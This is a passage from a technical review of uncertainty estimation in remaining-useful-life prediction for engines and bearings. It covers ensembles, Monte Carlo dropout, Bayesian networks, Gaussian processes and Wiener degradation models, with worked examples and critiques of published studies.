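The need to learn from incomplete records is greatest for bearings. *RULSurv* (Lillelund, Pannullo and colleagues, 2024) cites figures from the manufacturer SKF that about 90% of industrial bearings outlive the machine they are in and only about 0.5% are replaced because they failed. It tests survival models on five bearings run under heavy load, after hiding the failure times of a random 25% of the training examples. A linear survival model had an average error of 14.7 minutes, compared with 18.5 for a linear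 model that couldn't use the incomplete records. A more flexible survival model reached 12.6, but some of that gain may come from its flexibility rather than its use of incomplete records. The test was small, and in real maintenance records the failure times may not be missing at random. The models were also trained to predict when a detection algorithm would first find damage, which happens before the end of the bearing's life.

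Survival models based on age alone can be surprisingly accurate. Srinivasan and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve to the ages at which N-CMAPSS engines failed, using no sensor data. Its typical error was lower than their neural network's on two of three subsets, at 7.0 flights against 8.7 on one and 9.3 against 17.3 on the other. The Weibull model's 95% intervals contained every true value but were wider than necessary. Real fleets probably have less regular lifetimes than simulated ones, but an age-only model takes little work to fit and is worth trying before building a complicated network.

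They then combined the two models by multiplying their probability densities at each possible remaining life, dividing by a baseline density that assumes a constant failure rate, and rescaling the result to sum to one. The division avoids double-counting the general knowledge in both models. The combination had the lowest average error on all three subsets (6.1, 7.3 and 9.2 flights) and narrower intervals than either model alone. Its 95% intervals contained 95% of true values on two subsets and 86% on the third.

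Variance collapse would do particular damage here because the model with the smaller spread has more influence on the combined prediction. Suppose the age model predicts 50 flights for engine A with a standard deviation of 20, and the sensor network predicts 30 with a standard deviation of 10. If both distributions are normal and the baseline is nearly flat, the combined prediction is 34 flights with a standard deviation of about 9. If the network's standard deviation has collapsed to 2, the combined prediction is 30.2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the age model has almost no effect. The method also assumes that the two models' information is independent once the engine's state of health is known. Sensor data that indicate the engine's age, such as a count of operating hours, would break that assumption.

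### Predicting quantiles

A planner may only need a date by which no more than one engine in ten would have failed. Quantile regression predicts that date directly, without assuming a normal, Weibull or other distribution. The network minimises the pinball loss, which for a quantile level *τ* and a prediction *q* is *τ*(*y* − *q*) if the engine's actual remaining life *y* is longer than predicted and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if it is shorter.

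Suppose a model predicts a 10% quantile of 30 flights for engine A. The loss is 1 if the engine lasts 40 flights and 9 if it lasts 20. Lowering the prediction by one flight adds 0.1 to the loss for each engine that lasts longer than predicted and subtracts 0.9 for each one that fails sooner. These changes cancel out when one engine in ten fails sooner than predicted.

*Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) explains that a network can predict several quantiles at once if it has one output for each. The 50% quantile is the median lifetime, but the method does not give the mean. Engineers often train just two outputs, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles, and use them as the ends of a 90% interval, as *Relaxed Quantile Regression* (2024) describes. If lifetimes are skewed, this is not the narrowest interval that contains 90% of them.

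Quantile regression suits a large fleet with many complete records and lifetimes that fit no standard curve. It is a poor choice for a small fleet, because 33 engines provide only one or two failures below the 5% quantile. The ordinary pinball loss also needs exact lifetimes, so it can't use engines replaced early. A network that memorises the training labels can reach zero loss by setting every quantile for an input to that input's label. *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation* (2022) therefore adjusts the quantiles using errors on held-back data.

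### A turbofan test from 2025

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (Sharma, 2025) is the most detailed recent test of a heteroscedastic network on C-MAPSS. The network takes 30 flights at a time and outputs a mean and the logarithm of the variance, which keeps the variance positive. Sharma split the training and validation data by engine and capped the labels at 125 flights. The Gaussian loss is modified to weight windows with fewer than 30 flights left 2.5 times as heavily as those with 80 or more, and to include a small penalty on extreme variances.

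The typical errors (root-mean-square, in flights) were as follows:

| Subset | All test engines | Engines with 30 flights or fewer left |
|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 16.2 | 5.1 |
| FD002 | 19.3 | 6.9 |
| FD003 | 16.8 | 5.3 |
| FD004 | 20.0 | 7.2 |

These come from the best training runs, and the average run was 1 to 2 flights worse over all engines. Other networks do better overall, with errors of about 11 flights on FD001 and FD003. Errors near failure matter more for maintenance, and the weighting explains much of the network's accuracy there. Without it, the FD001 error near failure rose from 5.1 to 7.9 flights. The network correctly flagged 24 of the 25 FD001 engines that were close to failure and raised three false alarms. Sharma suggests extra inspections for engines whose predicted uncertainty is large relative to their predicted life.

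The 95% intervals contained between 93.5% and 95.2% of the true values, depending on the subset. That would be excellent calibration, but it is hard to reconcile with the reported spreads. On FD001 the average predicted standard deviation was 8.4 flights, about half the typical error of 16.2. If every engine had that spread and errors were normally distributed, the intervals would contain only about 69% of true values. Spreads that vary between engines could raise that percentage, but the errors Sharma reports for different stages of life imply an average standard deviation of about 15 flights. The code is public, so other researchers can check which number is wrong.

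Sharma describes the method as the first to learn aleatoric uncertainty on C-MAPSS, but Basora and colleagues list earlier networks with normal, logistic and Weibull outputs. In their benchmark on N-CMAPSS, a plain heteroscedastic network was about as accurate as the Bayesian alternatives and took less effort to train.

Sharma's method doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty. It uses a single network, so it can't show how much the predictions would change with different training engines. The variance output isn't purely aleatoric either, because training fits it to the whole error, including error from patterns that the network could have learned but didn't.

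The variance output can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained networks on a curve whose noise increased steadily from left to right, then tested them to the right of the training data. The true noise kept increasing, but a group of separately trained networks predicted noise that levelled off. A single network continued the trend, though nothing in its training guaranteed this. If engine A's fan begins to fail and the network has seen only compressor wear, its mean and variance are both unreliable, and the variance may still be small.

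## Measuring what the network does not know

The variance output of a single network describes the scatter around that network's prediction but does not show how different the prediction might have been. Many other settings of the weights would fit the same failure records about as well. These alternative networks make nearly the same predictions where records are plentiful, but their predictions can be far apart where records are sparse.

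Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty produce a collection of plausible networks, run all of them on the same sensor readings and measure how much the results differ. The methods differ mainly in how they find the networks and how much computing that takes.

### The law of total variance

Each network in the collection outputs a mean *μ* and a variance *σ*². To combine them, imagine picking one network at random and then drawing a remaining life *y* from its distribution. The variance of *y* is the average of *y*² minus the square of the average of *y*. Both averages follow from the networks' outputs, if E stands for the average over the networks:

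- For any one network, the average of *y*² is *σ*² + *μ*².
- Over all the networks, the average of *y*² is therefore E[*σ*²] + E[*μ*²].
- The average of *y* is E[*μ*].

Subtracting the square of E[*μ*] gives

Var(*y*) = E[*σ*²] + (E[*μ*²] − E[*μ*]²) = E[*σ*²] + Var(*μ*).

The law of total variance splits the ensemble's predictive variance into an aleatoric part, E[*σ*²], which is the average of the predicted variances, and an epistemic part, Var(*μ*), which is the variance of the predicted means. The epistemic part is zero if all the networks predict the same mean.

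Engine B is another hypothetical turbofan, of the same type as engine A. Suppose that five networks, all trained on the same records, make these predictions in flights:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Network 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A, mean | 38 | 42 | 40 | 46 | 34 |
| Engine A, standard deviation | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Engine B, mean | 31 | 37 | 40 | 43 | 49 |
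| Engine B, standard deviation | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.05 |

For engine A, the means average 40 and differ from that average by −2, 2, 0, 6 and −6. The squares of these differences average 16. The variances are 36, 25, 49, 36 and 36, which average 36.4. For engine B, every network predicts a variance of 16.4, and the squared differences are 81, 9, 0, 9 and 81, which average 36.

| | Mean | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
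|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 40 | 36.4 | 16 | 52.4 |
| Engine B | 40 | 16.4 | 36 | 52.4 |

Engines A and B both have a total standard deviation of 7.2 flights and a 95% interval of roughly 26 to 54 flights, so a planner who sees only the interval can't tell them apart. But if more failure records removed all the epistemic uncertainty, engine A's standard deviation would fall only to 6.0 flights, while engine B's would fall to 4.0.

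Engine A's two parts have standard deviations of 6.0 and 4.0, but the total standard deviation is 7.2 rather than 10.0, because it is the variances that add up. Charts that plot the parts as standard deviations, like those of Basora and colleagues, can therefore look inconsistent.

The five networks in this example give only a rough estimate of the epistemic part. Dividing the sum of engine A's squared differences by four instead of five, the usual small-sample correction, raises the estimate from 16 to 20. If the means follow a normal distribution, the typical error of such an estimate is about 70% of the true value with five networks, 38% with 15 and 14% with 100. An engineer should run more networks before acting on the difference between engines A and B.

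The equation is exact, but how well its two parts measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the networks. If the variance outputs have collapsed, the aleatoric part will be too small. The epistemic part leaves out any error that all the networks share. For example, if no training record contains a fan failure, all five networks may mistake one for slow compressor wear and predict similar lifetimes. The equation also averages the networks' variances, which hides their disagreement about the noise, such as the range from 5 to 7 flights among engine A's standard deviations.

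### Deep ensembles

The simplest way to get several networks is to train each one separately, as in the deep ensembles that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. An engineer trains the same heteroscedastic design several times on the same data, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, so training usually ends at different weights each time. To make a prediction, the engineer runs every network and combines the outputs with the law of total variance.

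The computation grows in proportion to the number of networks, although they can train in parallel. Basora and colleagues took 1.4 hours to train one heteroscedastic network on N-CMAPSS, so training five in sequence would take about 7 hours. The method needs no new code beyond the averaging.

The main assumption behind an ensemble is that random starting weights produce as much variety among the networks as the lack of data justifies, but nothing guarantees this. Basora and colleagues did not split the uncertainty of their ensembles into aleatoric and epistemic parts because they thought that five networks of identical design were too alike. Every network also learns from the same engines, a limitation that the bootstrap addresses by training each network on a random resample of the data. Zhao et al. (2020) objected that repeated resampling takes a lot of time, but it suits a small fleet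 well if the engineer resamples whole engines. The spread of the networks' forecasts then measures how much the forecast depends on which engines happened to fail.

The truck maker Scania has tested a deep ensemble on C-MAPSS. In *Ensemble Neural Networks for Remaining Useful Life (RUL) Prediction*, Srinivasan, Andresen and Holst (2023) trained 15 small recurrent networks on FD001, using windows of 100 flights and labels capped at 128. On the test engines, the typical error was 15.0 flights, and the 95% intervals contained 95.6% of the true values. The intervals were wide, averaging 47% of the range of lifetimes. A single network with a lognormal output, which they cite for comparison, had a typical error of 12.2 flights and intervals a third narrower, with 95.0% coverage.

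They then ran the same ensemble on engines from FD002 and FD003. Its epistemic uncertainty was much higher on FD002, where the engines fly under six conditions instead of one. On FD003 it was close to the FD001 level, and Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that those predictions could be trusted, though less than the ones for FD001. This conclusion is risky because FD003 includes fan faults that were not in the networks' training data, and methods trained on FD001 typically made larger errors on FD003 in tests by Lawal and colleagues. The Scania study does not report errors for FD002 or FD003, so it shows that the ensemble's disagreement rises under new flight conditions, but not that low disagreement means an accurate forecast.

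The aleatoric estimates were about the same on all three subsets. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that the networks had learned the noise level of FD001 and applied it to all three, and they advise trusting the aleatoric estimate only when the epistemic estimate is low.

They also split the uncertainty by entropy instead of variance. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is on a logarithmic scale. If the combined forecast is treated as normal, the epistemic part is half the difference between the logarithm of the total variance and the average logarithm of the networks' variances. This gives 0.19 for engine A and 0.58 for engine B, the same ranking as with variance. But the entropy measure depends on the ratio of disagreement to noise. If engine A's noise variance fell from 36.4 to 4 near the end of its life while the networks' means stayed as far apart, the epistemic variance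 would still be 16, but the entropy measure would rise to about 0.8. The two measures therefore need separate alarm thresholds.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a common way to prevent a network from memorising its training data. At each training step, the software switches off a random selection of units, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same sensor window through the network many times. Different units are switched off in each pass, so each pass acts as a slightly different network. If the network outputs a mean and a variance, the law of total variance applies to the passes as it does to the members of an ensemble.

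Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network and no extra weights, but each prediction takes many passes through it. Training can also take longer. Basora and colleagues needed 6.2 hours to train each dropout network and 1.4 hours for each heteroscedastic one, although they also used smaller batches for dropout.

Gal and Ghahramani gave the method a theoretical basis in 2016. They showed that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximates Bayesian inference, which treats the weights as having a probability distribution. The approximation is crude because each unit is either kept or dropped, with a probability that the engineer usually fixes in advance. Suppose engine A's prediction of 40 flights is the sum of 100 units that contribute 0.4 flights each. With a dropout rate of 10% in the last layer, the predictions have a standard deviation of 1.3 flights. The spread would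 be the same whether those weights came from 30 engines or 3,000, although epistemic uncertainty ought to shrink as records accumulate. More data can change the spread only by changing the weights, so the uncertainty estimate depends heavily on the chosen dropout rate.

In *Bayesian neural networks for uncertainty quantification in remaining useful life prediction*, Ochella, Dinmohammadi and Shafiee (2024) applied Monte Carlo dropout to FD001, using a 10% dropout rate and 1,000 passes for each test engine. The typical error was 38.9 flights, compared with 12 to 22 for the other methods they list. The 95% intervals were about 39 flights wide on average and contained only about 60% of the true lifetimes. For one engine with 85 flights left, the network predicted 24, with an interval of 15 to 35.

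Ochella and colleagues attribute the large error to training on likelihood instead of squared error. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Scania ensemble was also trained on likelihood and had an error of 15.0 flights on the same subset. Ochella and colleagues say they obtained the interval by sampling the mean prediction 1,000 times. If the interval comes only from those means, it leaves out the variance output, and that omission would help explain the poor coverage.

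*A Bayesian Deep Learning RUL Framework Integrating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2020) reports one of the few tests on real machines, using data from the hydraulic mechanisms of circuit breakers. The framework combines uncertainty about the network's weights with a chosen lifetime distribution. Basora and colleagues note that it uses dropout for the weights and was tried with normal, logistic and Weibull lifetime distributions.

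### Bayesian neural networks

Bayesian methods define a "plausible" network precisely. They begin with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the weights before any data. The likelihood *p*(*D*|*w*) is the probability of the recorded failures *D* if the weights are *w*. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data:

*p*(*w*|*D*) = *p*(*D*|*w*) *p*(*w*) / *p*(*D*).

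The denominator *p*(*D*), called the evidence, is the probability of the data averaged over all possible weights. The forecast is the average of the forecasts from all possible networks, with each network weighted by its posterior probability.

Suppose an engineer wants to estimate the average life of a new engine type and believes beforehand that it is about 200 flights, with a standard deviation of 30. Individual engines scatter around the average with a known standard deviation of 20. After *n* failures, the posterior variance of the average is 1/(1/30² + *n*/20²). The standard deviation of the engineer's estimate, which is the epistemic uncertainty, falls from 30 flights to 9.5 after four failures and 3.5 after 33. The scatter of 20 flights between engines is the aleatoric uncertainty, and it stays the same.

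The calculation is easy with one unknown, but the network that Basora and colleagues used has about 187,000 weights. Computing the evidence would mean averaging over every combination of their values, which is impossible in practice. Variational inference, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Stein variational gradient descent are three ways to approximate the posterior instead.

### Variational inference

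Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution *q*(*w*). Usually *q* gives each weight its own normal distribution, with a mean *m* and a standard deviation *s*, and treats the weights as independent. Training looks for the values of *m* and *s* that bring *q* as close as possible to the posterior. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and positive otherwise:

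KL(*q* ‖ posterior) = E<sub>*q*</sub>[ln *q*(*w*) − ln *p*(*w*|*D*)].

Here E<sub>*q*</sub> is the average over weights drawn from *q*. Replacing the posterior with the right-hand side of Bayes' rule gives

KL(*q* ‖ posterior) = ln *p*(*D*) − {E<sub>*q*</sub>[ln *p*(*D*|*w*)] − KL(*q* ‖ prior)}.

The quantity in braces is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It cannot exceed ln *p*(*D*), because the KL divergence on the left is never negative. The evidence doesn't depend on *q*, so raising the ELBO reduces that divergence by the same amount and brings *q* closer to the posterior, with no need to compute the evidence. The ELBO is higher when *q* favours weights that make the recorded failures probable, and lower when *q* is far from the prior.

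Blundell and colleagues introduced the standard training procedure, Bayes by Backprop, in 2015:

1. For each weight, draw a random number *ε* from a standard normal distribution and set the weight to *m* + *sε*.
2. Run the resulting network on a batch of sensor windows and estimate the ELBO.
3. Adjust every *m* and *s* in the direction that raises the ELBO, then repeat with new random numbers.

To make a prediction, the engineer draws perhaps 100 sets of weights from *q*, runs each network and applies the law of total variance.

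The network must now learn two numbers for each weight, and the random draws make training noisy. Basora and colleagues compared three versions that reduce this noise in different ways, and training took between 6.8 and 20.6 hours. The engineer must also choose a prior, which is difficult because a single weight has no physical meaning. Basora and colleagues used normal priors and tuned their width.

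Treating the weights as independent tends to make *q* too narrow. If two weights have a joint normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each weight only 44% of its true standard deviation. Weights in a network are often correlated, because an increase in one can make up for a decrease in another.

Della Libera tested variational inference on C-MAPSS in 2019. His convolutional network for FD001 grew from 45,230 learned numbers to 90,460, and he drew 150 sets of weights for each prediction. He then retrained it on random fractions of the data, averaging ten runs each time:

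| Share of FD001 training data | Typical error (flights) | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.5 | 11 |
| 50% | 14.6 | 41 |
| 25% | 15.4 | 77 |
| 12.5% | 17.6 | 129 |

The epistemic variance rose as the data shrank, as it should. It nearly quadrupled when he halved the data, although the error barely changed, so it may indicate a shortage of data before accuracy suffers. He does not say whether he removed random windows or whole engines. The test is less convincing if he removed random windows, because even an eighth of FD001's 17,731 windows would include examples from nearly all 100 engines, and the network would still have seen almost the full variety of lifetimes.

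Basora and colleagues separated the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for two of their N-CMAPSS test engines. The aleatoric part was much larger, especially in the variational networks, and shrank as failure approached. The epistemic part stayed roughly constant, which they attribute to its depending only on how well the training data cover an engine's life. But they trained the networks as if every window were separate evidence, which would make the epistemic part too small throughout.

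### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples network weights from the posterior without assuming a shape for it. It treats a set of weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose height is the negative logarithm of the posterior, so the most plausible weights lie in the valleys. It gives the ball a random push and simulates its motion in many small steps, using the slope of the landscape at each step. It then accepts or rejects the new position under a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. Repeating this produces a chain of weight sets, which appear in proportion to their posterior probability if the chain runs long enough.

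The result still depends on the prior and the likelihood, but not on an approximation such as independent weights. The method is slow because, in the basic version, every small step needs a pass through the entire training set. A chain of 1,000 samples with 50 steps between them would take 50,000 passes, compared with about 180 for Basora and colleagues' heteroscedastic network. The engineer must also store every sampled network. A chain that is too short may explore only one low-loss region, which makes the spread too small.

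Benker, Furtner and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing uncertainty information in remaining useful life estimation via Bayesian neural networks*, applied Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Bayes by Backprop to C-MAPSS with small dense and convolutional networks. They added the aleatoric part after training, as a normal distribution, and used the uncertainty to improve the predictions. Ochella and colleagues list typical errors on FD001 of 20.8 flights for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 21.8 for variational inference, but their references seem to be out of order, so it isn't clear which study produced the figures. A difference of one flight would hardly justify the extra computing for accuracy alone. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is more useful for checking, on a small network, approximations that need less computing.

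### Stein variational gradient descent

Stein variational gradient descent trains a fixed number of networks together and pushes them apart as they learn. Each network is called a particle. At every step, the algorithm moves particle *i* in the direction

(1/*M*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [*k*(*w*<sub>*j*</sub>, *w*<sub>*i*</sub>) ∇ ln *p*(*w*<sub>*j*</sub>|*D*) + ∇*k*(*w*<sub>*j*</sub>, *w*<sub>*i*</sub>)],

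where *M* is the number of particles, ∇ is the gradient with respect to *w*<sub>*j*</sub>, and the kernel *k* measures how similar two sets of weights are. The part with the posterior is a driving force that moves particles towards plausible weights, and neighbouring particles share their gradients. The gradient of the kernel is a repulsive force that stops the particles from ending up at the same weights. With a single particle the repulsion disappears, and the method reduces to ordinary training with a prior.

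The method takes about as much computation as an ensemble with *M* members, plus a comparison of every pair of particles at each step. All the particles must train at the same time, whereas ensemble members can train separately. The repulsion acts on the weights rather than the predictions, which is a weakness because two networks with quite different weights can make identical predictions, for example if one is a copy of the other with two hidden units swapped.

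Della Libera, Andreoli and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, were the first to apply the method to RUL. They trained ten particles of a small dense network on each C-MAPSS subset and compared them with variational inference and ordinary training. The typical errors, in flights, are averages over ten runs with test labels capped at 125:

| Subset | Ordinary training | Variational inference | Stein, ten particles |
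|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 13.2 |
| FD002 | 38.9 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| FD003 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 12.3 |
| FD004 | 36.2 | 21.8 | 21.0 |

The Stein networks had the lowest error on every subset. Their gains over ordinary training on FD002 and FD004 were large mostly because the ordinary network failed to train properly there. With a convolutional network, the three methods had much closer errors on those subsets, and ordinary training was slightly better than Stein on FD003. The study also compares ten Stein networks with only one ordinary network. Averaging ten ordinary networks would probably reduce the error too, so using that average as the baseline would have been a better test of the repulsive force.

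The evidence on uncertainty is weaker. Della Libera and colleagues found that the Stein forecasts were narrower than the variational ones and took this as a sign of better training. But they did not measure how often the intervals contained the true lifetime, so the narrower forecasts could equally be overconfident. The spread did have some practical value when they lowered each forecast by its standard deviation multiplied by the share of late predictions in the training data. On FD001 this improved the C-MAPSS score, which penalises late predictions more heavily than early ones, from 334 to 318. If half of the training predictions were late, engine A's forecast of 40 flights, with an epistemic standard deviation of 4, would fall to 38.

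### Deep Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts from similarity to past cases, without a fixed set of weights. The engineer chooses a kernel, which sets how strongly the outputs for two inputs are correlated. The correlation falls as the inputs become less alike. Given the training data, the model calculates a mean and a variance for any new input. The variance is small near the training inputs and grows with distance from them, so the model can widen its forecast for unfamiliar readings, and the engineer does not have to train several copies of it.

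Exact Gaussian processes are impractical for large data sets because they require inverting a matrix with one row and one column for every training example, and the work grows with the cube of the number of examples. For 530,000 sensor readings, the matrix would take up about 2 terabytes. Practical versions summarise the data with a few hundred representative inputs, called inducing points. A single kernel may also be a poor measure of similarity for raw sensor data. Deep Gaussian processes pass the output of one layer of Gaussian processes to another, so the model can learn which differences between readings matter.

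In *Uncertainty-Aware Remaining Useful Life Predictors* (2021), Biggio, Wieland and colleagues trained several versions on six N-CMAPSS engines and tested them on three. The best was a deep sigma point process, which replaces the random samples passed between layers with a small set of learned points. They trained it directly on the quality of the final forecast instead of the usual ELBO, which they found harmed the uncertainty estimates. Its typical error was 7.38 flights, about the same as the 7.31 for Monte Carlo dropout. Its average negative log-likelihood was 3.10, against 4.26 for dropout, so it typically gave the true lifetime about three times as much probability density. Nemani and colleagues have published code that applies several methods to the same N-CMAPSS subset.

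One of the test engines flew shorter and lower routes than the training engines. The deep sigma point process gave it wider intervals late in life than it gave the other two test engines, as an engineer would want. However, this is only one engine, and the model receives altitude and speed, which differed for this engine, as inputs. Basora and colleagues found no such widening with other methods for engines whose wear went beyond the training range. Unfamiliar wear is harder to detect because it appears only through small shifts in several sensors.

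The model separates the two kinds of uncertainty less cleanly than the theory suggests. It has one variance that changes with the input, usually interpreted as epistemic, and a noise variance that is the same for every input. The noise variance therefore can't follow the shrinking scatter in failure times. The other variance absorbs the change, so part of what looks epistemic is aleatoric, though the total variance can still be accurate. Biggio and colleagues also point out that these models are not straightforward to extend to sequences of readings, whereas dropout works with any network design.

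### Reporting one part as the whole

Many studies estimate only one kind of uncertainty and present it as the forecast's uncertainty. Zhao et al. named several Bayesian RUL studies that model only the uncertainty in the weights. Della Libera did the same in 2019 by setting the noise variance to zero. His 2024 study with Andreoli and colleagues uses a fixed loss with no variance output, so its forecasts also leave out the scatter between engines. Other studies, such as Sharma's, leave out the uncertainty in the weights instead.

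Engines A and B show how much this matters. Suppose the full forecasts are correct and roughly normal, so that the 95% interval for both engines is 40 ± 14.2 flights. Leaving out one part has these effects:

| | Interval from epistemic part only | Interval from aleatoric part only |
|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 40 ± 7.8, contains the truth 72% of the time | 40 ± 11.8, contains the truth 90% of the time |
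| Engine B | 40 ± 11.8, contains the truth 90% of the time | 40 ± 7.9, contains the truth 73% of the time |

Neither shortcut is safe for a whole fleet, because the larger part differs from one engine to the next.

With real predictions the shortfall can be much worse. Della Libera's epistemic variance of 11 on FD001 corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.4 flights, but his typical error was 14.5 flights. If the errors were normal and all forecasts had that spread, his 95% intervals would contain only about 35% of the true lifetimes. On FD002 the epistemic variance was 0.7 and the typical error 29.9 flights, so the intervals would contain about 4%. The small variance shows only that training left little uncertainty about the network's weights, which doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of when those engines would fail.

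The usual fix is to add a variance output to every network in the ensemble and report the total variance. *Remaining Useful Life Prediction Accounting for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (Zio, 2024) instead combines Bayes by Backprop with an ensemble to capture both parts. Some engineers keep their existing networks and estimate the noise afterwards from the prediction errors. Errors on held-back engines already include the effect of poorly determined weights, so adding the epistemic variance to them counts that effect twice. If engines like A have an average squared error of 52.4 on held-back data, adding the epistemic variance of 16 would give an inflated total of 68.4. Errors on the training engines can understate the noise, because a network that has memorised those engines makes almost no errors on them.

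## Degradation models updated for each machine

A trained network applies the same weights to every engine, so new readings from engine A change only the network's input. Reliability engineers have long used degradation models, which are updated with readings from the individual machine. These models treat growing damage as a random process, and the predicted lifetime is the time at which damage first reaches a failure threshold. A degradation model has few parameters, so it needs fewer failure records than a network, but the engineer must assume how damage grows.

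*What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (Clark, Min and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tyre tread. A tyre whose tread has fallen below the limit still rolls, but it is no longer safe, so engineers count it as a "soft failure". Mechanics can measure the tread long before then, so a model can predict lifetimes even if few or no tyres have reached the limit.

### The Wiener process and its lifetime distribution

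The simplest common choice is the Wiener process with drift. If *x*<sub>0</sub> is the damage at the start, the damage at time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *x*<sub>0</sub> + *μt* + *σB*(*t*),

where *μ* is the drift, or average damage per flight, and *B*(*t*) is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over *t* flights has mean 0 and variance *t*. Each flight therefore adds damage with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The measured damage can also fall from one flight to the next, as sensor-based damage indicators often do.

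If the damage is still a distance *d* below the threshold, the remaining life *t* has the probability density

*f*(*t*) = *d* / √(2π*σ*²*t*³) × exp[−(*d* − *μt*)² / (2*σ*²*t*)].

This is the inverse Gaussian distribution. Its mean is *d*/*μ*, the distance divided by the speed, and its variance is *dσ*²/*μ*³. The process runs for about *d*/*μ* flights and each flight adds a variance of *σ*², which makes *dσ*²/*μ* in units of damage squared. Dividing by *μ*² converts this to flights squared.

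The distribution is skewed, with a longer tail towards late failures. The model also needs a real trend, because *On competing risk and degradation processes* notes that the mean and variance are infinite if the drift is zero. Engineers therefore often start the model when a fault appears. For example, *A Joint Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming Approach* (Okumuşoğlu, Basciftci and Kocuk, 2022), which schedules maintenance for power-grid generators and transmission lines, models only the stage after a component has become defective.

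### Learning the drift from one engine

Suppose that engine A's compressor has a damage index that starts at 0 when a fault begins, and that the engine fails when the index reaches 100. In past engines with this fault, the drift averaged 1 per flight and varied between engines with a variance of 0.04. The diffusion variance *σ*² is 4 per flight. The engineer uses the past engines as a prior for engine A's drift, a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.04, and updates it by Bayes' rule. After *t* flights with total damage *x*, the drift has a normal posterior with variance *v* and mean *m*:

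1/*v* = 1/0.04 + *t*/*σ*²,

*m* = *v* (1/0.04 + *x*/*σ*²).

At flight 50 the index is 60. Then 1/*v* = 25 + 12.5 = 37.5, and *m* = (25 + 15)/37.5 = 1.07. Engine A's average was 1.2 per flight, but the prior has the same weight as 100 flights of readings, so it pulls the estimate most of the way towards 1. The remaining distance is 40, and the expected RUL is 40/1.07 = 37.5 flights.

The random path ahead is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, and its variance is *dσ*²/*m*³. Uncertainty about the drift is the epistemic part. A small change in the drift changes *d*/*m* by about *d*/*m*² times as much, so the epistemic variance is roughly (*d*/*m*²)²*v*. The forecasts at the start of the fault, at flight 50 and at flight 80, when the index has reached 88, are as follows:

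| Flight | Damage | Drift estimate | Expected RUL | Aleatoric standard deviation | Epistemic standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 60 | 1.07 | 37.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 88 | 1.04 | 11.5 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

As the horizon shortens, the epistemic part of the variance shrinks faster than the aleatoric part. *From Winding-Fault Geometry to Reliability* (Widjiantoro, Indriawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same Bayesian update to electric motors, and its formula for future damage shows why. The variance of the damage *r* flights ahead is *rσ*² + *r*²*v*. The aleatoric term, *rσ*², grows in proportion to the horizon because random variation partly cancels out from flight to flight. The epistemic term, *r*²*v*, grows with the square of the horizon because a wrong drift adds the same error on every flight. For a new fault on engine A, the two terms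 are equal 100 flights ahead, which is also the expected life.

Most of the fall from 5.7 to 1.6 comes from the shorter distance to the threshold, because the standard deviation of the drift only falls from 0.16 at flight 50 to 0.15 at flight 80. Taking ten exact readings per flight instead of one would not reduce this standard deviation any faster, because the drift estimate depends only on the total damage and the elapsed time. The extra readings would help the engineer estimate *σ*², which the example takes as known.

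Some planners leave out epistemic uncertainty. Okumuşoğlu and colleagues update the drift of each component but put only its posterior mean into the inverse Gaussian formula. For engine A, this would reduce the total standard deviation from 28 to 20 at the start of the fault, but only from 6.7 to 6.5 at flight 80, which hardly matters.

Using only the mean drift also shortens the forecast slightly, because a drift below the mean lengthens life more than a drift the same amount above it shortens life. *Structural Online Damage Identification and Dynamic Reliability Prediction Method* gives a formula for the expected RUL that includes the uncertainty in the drift. For engine A at flight 50, the formula gives 38.4 flights, compared with 37.5 using the mean drift.

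This is the clearest separation of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty of any method for predicting RUL, although some researchers object that a two-way split does not suit prognostics. It is clear partly because the epistemic part covers only one unknown number, the drift, while the model treats the diffusion variance, the threshold and the straight-line trend as certain.

### Gamma processes, particle filters and hidden Markov models

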